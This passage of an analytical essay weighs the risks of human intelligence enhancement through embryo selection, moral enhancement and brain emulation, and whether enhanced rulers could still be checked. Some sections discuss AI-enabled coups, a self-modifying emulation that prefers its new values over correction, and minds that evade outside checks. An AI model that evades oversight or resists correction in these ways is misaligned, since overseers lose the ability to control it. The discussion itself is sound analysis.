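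A genetic score that perfectly captured the effects of common variants could explain about 10% of the variation in agreeableness. Real scores probably explain a few per cent at most, because researchers can only estimate the effect of each variant. In 2019 Andrea Allegrini and colleagues used genetic scores to predict up to 11% of the variation in intelligence among British adolescents, about as much as a perfect score could explain for agreeableness.

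### The gain from picking the best embryo

The expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, compared with choosing one at random, is

E[max of n] × √(R²/2) standard deviations.

Here n is the number of embryos and R² is the share of the trait's variation that the score predicts. E[max of n] is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a bell curve will be, on average. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The 2 appears because the embryos are siblings, and the variance among siblings is only about half that among unrelated people.

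If a score for agreeableness has an R² of 0.01, the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × √0.005, or about 0.11 standard deviations. That would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If a score for intelligence has an R² of 0.10, the gain is about 0.34 standard deviations, or five IQ points. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten would raise the gains to only 0.18 standard deviations for agreeableness and 0.56 for intelligence.

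These figures assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. That is roughly true for personality, according to Schwaba and colleagues, but scores for intelligence predict less well between siblings, partly because they also reflect advantages that whole families share. Saskia Selzam and colleagues found in 2019 that scores for cognitive traits predicted differences between families about 60% more strongly than differences between siblings. Adjusting for this would reduce the gain in intelligence from 0.34 to about 0.21, still nearly twice the gain in agreeableness.

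Althaus and Baumann suggest rejecting only embryos with extreme scores for the dark traits, such as those above the 99th percentile. They do not want to make everyone much nicer, because very trusting people are easy to exploit and a little narcissism may be useful in a politician. Many of these traits share genetic influences, so selecting against one should reduce the others too.

With today's accuracy, this would achieve very little. Suppose a score predicts 1% of the variation in sadism and parents reject the 1% of embryos with the highest scores. Only about 2% of the rejected embryos would have grown up to be among the most sadistic 1% of people, so about 98% of that group would still be born. The plan needs far more accurate scores, and Althaus and Baumann accept that selecting on personality would probably be difficult.

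### Why intelligence would rise faster than kindness

Parents who cared about both traits would still mostly select for intelligence. Suppose they value one standard deviation of kindness as much as one of intelligence, and choose the best of ten embryos on the two scores combined. If R² is 0.01 for the kindness score and 0.10 for the intelligence score, and the traits have no genetic link, their child would gain about 0.33 standard deviations of intelligence and only 0.03 of kindness. The intelligence score varies more between embryos, so it usually determines the choice.

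In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives a general reason to expect this imbalance: "If a trait is hard to measure, it's hard to increase." Researchers need data on hundreds of thousands of people to build a good score, and some kinds of data cost much less to collect than others. Almost every large health study records how long participants spent in education, which is genetically related to intelligence. Few include a long personality test, and none can measure how participants would behave if they commanded an army.

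*An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* (Alemu, Terskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes polygenic scores for 61 traits. The score for educational attainment predicts about three percentage points more of the variation than the previous version did, and only the score for height improved more. A trait needed an expected accuracy of only 1% to be included, which shows how weak many scores still are.

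Agreeableness is also a more doubtful target than intelligence. Schwaba and colleagues found that the genetic variants linked to it were less consistent between groups than those for the other Big Five traits. They suggest that cultures may judge the same behaviour differently. For example, if Americans consider sarcasm ruder than British people do, genes that make people sarcastic would be more strongly linked to low agreeableness in the United States.

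Agreeable people may also be more obedient. In 2015 Laurent Bègue and colleagues published a follow-up of 66 people who had taken part in a fake television game show based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. A presenter had told them to give another contestant what they thought were painful electric shocks. The more agreeable and conscientious participants had tended to give stronger shocks. The sample was small, but the result suggests that selecting for agreeableness could produce people who are slow to refuse a terrible order.

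Stronger genetic methods could make the imbalance worse. Benson-Tilsen's goal of seven standard deviations would require combining many variants, which goes far beyond choosing among ten embryos. Unless genetic scores for character improved greatly by then, such a child would be extraordinarily intelligent but no more likely than other children to be kind. Althaus and Baumann urge special caution here because they think the risks from extremely intelligent sadists or psychopaths would outweigh any plausible benefit.

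### Restricting access to good people

Yudkowsky and Soares want to enhance visibly altruistic people first, but Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement will be open to everyone, because he considers restricting it largely infeasible and "morally and ethically very fraught".

His reasons are partly moral and partly political. He sees a strong moral case for an inventor to share a method with everyone immediately, though he does not think it is an obligation. A group that kept such an advantage for people it approved of would also provoke conflict, and he thinks much of the anger would be justified. The case for sharing is strongest for genetic methods, because parents use the same technology to protect their children from disease, and a clinic could hardly refuse some families that protection because of their personalities.

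The first users of openly available enhancement would not be a random sample of humanity. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that they would be unusually willing to ignore warnings and break norms, since cautious people would wait. Some might be overconfident. Parents might want gifted children to serve their ideology or cause, and a government willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to work on dangerous technology.

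One response is to screen people for powerful positions and leave access to enhancement open. A laboratory could refuse to hire an enhanced person it did not trust, as a government can refuse someone access to secrets. This avoids denying anybody a medical treatment. It also involves fewer people, and the invented example suggests that screening helps most when numbers are small. But it works only if enhanced people need someone else's permission to become powerful, and a capable enough person might not.

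### Making people more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would rather improve people's morals than select those who are already good. In 2008 they argued that increasing intelligence without also improving morality could be disastrous, because it is usually easier to do great harm than great good. Most drivers could kill several people by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. If enhancement lets more people build terrible weapons, even a tiny malicious minority could cause a catastrophe.

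Persson and Savulescu think altruism and a sense of justice are partly biological, so drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them. They called for research into such methods alongside research into enhancing intelligence. They argued that safe moral enhancements should be compulsory if anyone develops them, since the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

The philosopher John Harris objected that this would threaten people's freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value, and that better reasoning and education are safer ways to improve conduct. Persson and Savulescu replied that naturally kind people are no less free than others, so a drug that made people kinder would not make them less free. That is a good answer if the drug only strengthens motives a person can still weigh against others, but a weaker one if it makes some actions impossible.

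A bigger problem is that no known treatment works. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, once looked promising because a 2005 experiment found that it made people more trusting with money, but a larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect on trust. In 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that it made Dutch men favour their own group, which is the wrong effect if the concern is exclusionary ideologies. Even a treatment that worked in ordinary people might not keep working after enhancement.

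### Who decides what good character is

Both screening and moral enhancement require somebody to define good character, and that person would have great power over everyone else. Althaus and Baumann worry that a government might select against all rebellion and independence by calling them "antisocial tendencies", which could make a dictatorship almost permanent. It might also use a test of malevolence to discredit its opponents. For these reasons, Althaus and Baumann thought in 2020 that campaigning publicly for genetic selection against malevolence would be premature.

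Governments have misused psychiatry in this way before. In 1969 the Soviet authorities arrested General Petro Grigorenko, who had campaigned for the Crimean Tatars, a people Stalin had deported. Psychiatrists declared him mentally ill, citing his "reformist ideas", and the state confined him for about five years. Misuse of genetic selection would be harder to undo, because the people who might have objected would never be born.

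Well-meaning people could also get the definition wrong. In 1964 most white South Africans would have thought that Mandela, a convicted saboteur, should obviously be kept away from power. General Xu Qinxian, who refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, would have failed any loyalty test his superiors designed. A fair test would have to pass both men and still reject Mugabe, who in 1980 sounded as forgiving as Mandela later did.

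Letting several independent bodies choose leaders, each with its own idea of good character, would reduce the damage from any single mistake, but it would also make it more likely that at least one of them approved somebody dangerous. A single strict standard would make that less likely, but everyone who met it might share the same fault and fail to see it in one another.

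## Would restraint survive enhancement?

Even if selectors chose only trustworthy people, they would have judged them before the enhancement. It would change what those people could do and might also change what they wanted. Whether they would still refrain from mass violence depends partly on what had restrained them before. A leader keeps his values and character as his abilities grow, unless the procedure alters them. His creditors, judges and generals may not become more capable, so they could lose the ability to restrain him.

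| Source of restraint | Where it mostly lies | What a large gain in ability could do |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of force | Surroundings, though a leader's aims determine which losses matter to him | Make force cheaper, but also make peaceful methods cheaper |
| Inclusive values | The leader's mind, and a tradition that other people repeat | Correct false beliefs about threats, or supply new reasons to exclude people |
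| Character | The leader's mind | Probably little if the gain is modest; unknown if it is very large |
| Institutions | Surroundings | Weaken them, unless other people gain ability too |

### When force and persuasion both become easier

Greater ability makes bargaining and persuasion easier as well as violence. Gorbachev would have endangered Western credit and his own reforms by sending troops into Poland. A much more capable ruler might have found a way to crush Solidarity and keep the credit, perhaps by hiding who was responsible. But he might also have found a way to win Solidarity over.

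Suppose a ruler can reach the same goal by force or peacefully. Let F measure the practical drawbacks of force, P those of the peaceful method, and M how much he minds the killing itself, with M negative if he wants the victims dead. He uses force if F + M < P. If enhancement divides F and P by k, he uses force if M < (P − F)/k. As k grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and his choice comes to depend almost entirely on whether M is positive or negative.

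| Invented figures | Total cost of force | Cost of peaceful method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler who dislikes killing, before enhancement | 60 + 20 = 80 | 100 | Force |
| Same ruler, ten times as able | 6 + 20 = 26 | 10 | Peaceful |
| Ruler who wants a group dead, before enhancement | 100 − 20 = 80 | 60 | Peaceful |
| Same ruler, ten times as able | 10 − 20 = −10 | 6 | Force |

On these assumptions, enhancement would make a leader with inclusive values less dangerous, but would free a hateful leader who had been held back only by the difficulty of using force, as one would expect from Thorsen's argument about unconstrained rulers. The model assumes that a peaceful method exists, which is false for someone whose goal is to eliminate a group. It also assumes that force and peaceful methods become easier in the same proportion. Force might become easier much faster, particularly if machines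 did the fighting.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

Rulers have always needed many people to carry out a massacre, and those people sometimes hesitate, as officials did in Leipzig. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and others, argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the systems could seize or keep power without persuading many people to help. The paper recommends that developers build systems that refuse to assist a coup, and that several parties oversee the most capable ones. These measures would restore part of the safeguard, provided that a ruler could not retrain the systems.

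An ordinary dictator could also use obedient machines, so the danger does not depend on enhancing anybody. But these machines affect how much enhancement matters. A person with an IQ of 200 still has one body, has to sleep, and would need other people to guard the prisons, whereas a person with obedient machines might not need those guards. Stopping frontier AI development first, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would reduce this danger but not eliminate the systems that already exist.

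An emulated brain might not need a separate AI, because its operator could copy the brain. Thousands of copies could staff a ministry or control an army's drones. They would start with the same values as the original, so they would probably refuse only the orders that the original would have refused.

### Whether ordinary people could still check the enhanced

Benson-Tilsen uses "intrinsic regulatory escape" in *HIA and X-risk part 2* for the possibility that society could not control very intelligent people because they would be so unusual. Other people might not understand what they were doing or notice when they were overconfident. Arguments that persuade most people might not persuade them, and punishing them might be impractical. They might also grow up without enough peers or sympathy. The world might look so foolish to them that they felt it urgently needed shaking up, much as many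 revolutionaries have felt.

Benson-Tilsen was writing about people who might build dangerous AI, but most of these worries would apply to a ruler too. A minister can object to a plan for mass deportation because she understands it. If the case for the plan rested on reasoning that only the president could follow, she would have to accept the plan on trust or block it without being able to say where the reasoning went wrong.

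People would not need to follow an enhanced leader's reasoning to recognise a massacre. They can forbid an act without being able to refute every argument for it, and anyone can tell when a term limit has expired. Simple rules like these should work better than rules that require judging whether a policy is wise when the leader is more intelligent than the people applying them. But someone still has to enforce them, and an enhanced president would probably be better than an ordinary one at finding ways around them.

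Checks on enhanced people might also fail suddenly. Benson-Tilsen compares the problem to tax evasion and pirated media, where evaders can get far enough ahead that enforcement stops working. If the checks failed this way, years of earlier good behaviour would not show that the checks were still strong.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) claims that augmented people with an IQ above 250 would be just as dangerous to everyone else as an artificial superintelligence. An IQ of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, while Benson-Tilsen's goal is seven, or an IQ of 205. The claim considers only people's ability, not what they want. The paper argues more persuasively that nobody should rely on intelligent agents whose safety is unverified to ensure that others are safe. This applies to any plan for enhanced people to supervise one another.

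An emulated ruler could also think too fast for institutions to restrain it, and could avoid death. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a biological brain would experience almost three years each day. If a court took a month to reach a ruling, the emulation would have about 80 years of subjective time to prepare a response. Stalin's death in 1953 led to the release of large numbers of prisoners, and Mao's in 1976 brought the Cultural Revolution to an end. An emulation would not age, and with backup copies it could rule indefinitely and would have little reason to fear an assassin.

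### Whether the enhanced would check one another

Other enhanced people might be able to restrain an enhanced ruler even if ordinary people could not. This is one reason Benson-Tilsen hopes enhancement will be widely available. A small group with sole access might drift morally away from everyone else. Someone working on a dangerous project can also tell himself that his critics do not understand it, but that might be harder if many people who were plainly smarter and better informed than he was all wanted him to stop.

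Peer checks could greatly reduce the risk. In the earlier example, each of twenty enhanced people has an independent 5% chance of becoming dangerous, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If they have equal power and it takes a majority to overpower the rest, the dangerous ones could prevail only if there were at least eleven of them, and the chance of that is about one in two billion.

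That tiny figure depends on their failures being independent. If there were also a 1% chance that a shared flaw would make all twenty dangerous together, the overall risk would be about 1%, roughly twenty million times as high. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that the first large group of enhanced people might become a close community whose members made the same mistakes and spoke with one voice, so that they noticed one another's flaws less. Outsiders might trust them too much, or might persecute them and so make them antisocial or reckless. Copies of a single emulation would be an extreme case, since a thousand of them could all have the same flaw.

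The calculation also depends on the majority stopping a dangerous minority before it can do much harm. But if harm is easier than help, as Persson and Savulescu argued, one enhanced person might cause a disaster that nineteen others could not undo. Benson-Tilsen draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same point. He thinks extra intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones, because good projects need more ideas.

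Even if the members of a group restrained one another perfectly, outsiders might not be protected. Washington respected the authority of Congress while ordering troops to destroy Haudenosaunee towns, and democracies have killed large numbers of people who could not vote in their elections. Enhanced people could hold honest elections among themselves and still agree to mistreat everyone else. To prevent that, ordinary people would need some power of their own, or the enhanced would have to keep seeing them as members of the same society.

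### What better judgement would reveal

Greater intelligence might make leaders less violent by helping them foresee the consequences of violence. Benson-Tilsen argues that people deceive themselves more easily about distant, abstract dangers than about immediate ones, and that understanding a danger makes it feel more immediate. Someone who knows how HIV spreads will pull away from a contaminated needle, even though they can't see the virus. A ruler who could picture the course of a civil war just as clearly might hold back from starting one.

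Some leaders in the historical cases would probably have done less harm with better judgement. Stalin killed people for plots that did not exist. Nyerere might not have forced millions of farmers to move if he had foreseen how far their harvests would fall. Mandela's fear that a civil war would leave lasting bitterness was a good forecast, and it gave him a reason for restraint.

But a leader with better judgement can also foresee the losses that restraint will bring. Gorbachev promised Eastern Europeans freedom of choice partly because he expected them to choose a reformed socialism. If he had been a better forecaster, he would have known in 1988 that he was about to lose the whole bloc, and he might never have made the promise.

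Intelligence has not prevented atrocities. The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, and all of them scored above average. Hermann Göring scored 138. People who reach high office tend to be clever, so this does not suggest that intelligence made them worse, only that it did not stop them. John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, argued around 1950 for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. He wrongly thought war was inevitable, but he did not have the authority to order an attack.

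Studies of ordinary crime are more encouraging. In 2012 Thomas Frisell and colleagues reported on about 700,000 Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test when called up for military service. Those with higher scores were less likely to have been convicted of a violent crime. But clever offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. Every man in the study also knew he could go to prison, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave if nobody could punish them.

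Benson-Tilsen also offers a more general argument for optimism, the reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would make the world safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This argument is reasonable for a small gain for everybody, but much weaker for a huge gain that only a few people receive, because that also changes the balance of power.

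Inclusive values may not grow with intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that improving people's values depends less on new ideas than on time, empathy and deciding what to care about. If so, an enhanced leader might become much better at achieving his aims without caring about any more people than before.

### Starting with a good mind

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed enhancement, which he called augmentation, as one way to control a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. Its makers would start with a mind that already had acceptable motives, such as a person's, and make it smarter. The appeal is that nobody would have to design good motives for a machine or write down human values precisely enough for a computer to follow.

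John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes two ways that enhancing a person could go wrong. Enhancement might exaggerate existing flaws, so enhancing Florence Nightingale might be wonderful and enhancing Hitler a nightmare. It might also corrupt someone who began with good intentions. Danaher imagines a super-rational person concluding that it is wrong to bring people into existence and that humanity's annihilation would be the best outcome.

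The person in Danaher's example could reach that conclusion without becoming any less kind. Someone who hates suffering might get there by following that one value much further than people normally do. Most people who meet such an argument assume it contains a mistake, even if they cannot find it. A far more intelligent person might trust the argument instead, and might have been right to trust similar arguments many times before. Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power for the good of the tribe is useful here because following it means distrusting certain conclusions however good the reasoning seems.

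Copying an admirable person does not guarantee an admirable copy either. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider using someone like Gandhi as a template and point out that a replica could behave unexpectedly if its makers got physical details wrong or if it had different experiences, just as identical twins can lead very different lives.

### Modest genetic gains

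Embryo selection or editing does not alter an existing person's values, because an embryo has none. The child develops values while growing up, influenced by parents, friends and teachers as well as genes. Mineault and colleagues write that evolution gave human brains strong constraints that allow people to learn from and take part in society. A child with unusually many variants for high intelligence would probably still have those constraints, since those variants also occur in ordinary people.

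Yudkowsky and Soares also have modest gains in mind, so their researchers would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger. Parents and teachers would have about two decades to notice if something was going wrong, and doctors could compare the first children with others before anyone attempted a larger gain.

But some supporters hope for large gains. Benson-Tilsen calculates that existing genetic scores could in principle support an increase of about 50 IQ points, if laboratories learned to combine enough variants in one embryo. That would raise an average child to a level that about one person in 2,000 reaches naturally. His eventual goal is a level that one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He does not want to go further because he thinks changing how humans develop carries too many risks. But only about 117 billion people have ever lived, so there has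 probably never been anyone at even that level to learn from.

Growing up among other people would also do less to protect such a child if the others could not keep up. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some very bright children become attached to ambitious solitary projects because they have too few peers, and that having many more would help. He admits this is speculative. Peers might make such children more cooperative, but together they could also form the kind of close, uncritical group he worries about elsewhere.

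### Fast changes in an emulated brain

An emulation would be much harder to keep stable. As Benson-Tilsen points out, scientists understand the fast electrical activity of neurons better than the slower processes that thinking also depends on. The deeper parts of the brain, which matter especially for motives and emotions, contain more varied structures than the outer cortex and would be harder to copy accurately. Engineers would probably fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation work. They might not notice a slight loss of sympathy for strangers, though they could easily tell if the emulation had lost its ability to do mathematics.

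Even an accurate copy might behave differently. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a proposal by Daniel Eth to emulate particularly moral people, but warns that an emulation might be less moral than the original because its environment and abilities would be so different. The emulation would have no ordinary body and could gain great power soon after it began to run. If power corrupts people, as some experiments suggest, that effect would add to the effects of any change in the brain.

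An emulation could also revise itself. People change their habits through effort and practice, but they cannot rewire their neurons at will. An emulation with access to its own code could try thousands of changes that each seemed harmless. If each revision had a 0.1% chance of damaging an important value, and the chances were independent, the chance of some damage after 1,000 revisions would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An emulation running at high speed might make that many revisions in a day.

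An emulation would usually have some reason to be careful about enhancing itself, because a later version with different aims would stop working towards what it cares about now. It might therefore test each change on a copy and keep backups. But the version deciding whether to restore a backup would be the one that had changed, and it might prefer its new values. A cruel or fanatical emulation would have the same reason to protect its values from correction.

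Other people could reduce these risks by controlling the emulation's code, limiting its speed and approving each revision. But these are again outside checks, which would work only while the emulation could not evade them.

### What is known about values in a changing brain

Nobody has yet raised an adult's intelligence by 50 points or run an emulation of a human brain, so nobody has observed how either would affect a person's values. The available evidence concerns ordinary ageing, injury, illness and animals.

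Personality is fairly stable in ordinary life, especially among older people. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies in 2000 and estimated how closely people's personality scores matched their scores about seven years later. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. That is some reason to prefer enhancing mature adults, whose character has mostly settled. But the people in these studies kept roughly the same brains and abilities throughout.

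Brain injury can impair a person's conduct without reducing their intelligence. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant, known as EVR, who lost part of his frontal lobes during surgery for a tumour. Afterwards he scored very highly on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt, could not keep a job and divorced twice. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with normal intelligence and damage to a nearby region. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several. Idealists who kill often give a similar justification, though the patients were only answering questions about imaginary cases.

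Disease can have similar effects. In 2015, Madeleine Liljegren and colleagues reviewed the records of 2,397 patients with dementia and related disorders. Of those with a form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly affects behaviour, 37% had begun to break the law during their illness, compared with about 8% of those with Alzheimer's disease. Typical offences included theft and traffic violations rather than serious violence.

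Treatments that improve one function can disturb another. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease help patients move by imitating the brain chemical dopamine, which also affects motivation. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the others. Adding neurons can also cause problems. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues made mouse embryos grow extra neurons in part of the cortex, and the mice became less sociable and behaved more repetitively.

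A commenter in *Superintelligence 14*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, used brain injury to argue that added abilities might destabilise an emulation's self-control. The comparison is only partly fair, because injury and dementia destroy tissue and a good enhancement would not. But these cases show that a person can keep a high IQ and lose much of the character that made others trust him, so intelligence tests alone would not show whether an enhancement had been safe.

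Researchers could learn more by starting with small, reversible enhancements in adults, then following their conduct for years and interviewing relatives, who may notice changes the person does not. Such a study could detect a loss of patience or kindness in everyday life, but it could not show how the same people would behave if they commanded an army and nobody could stop them.
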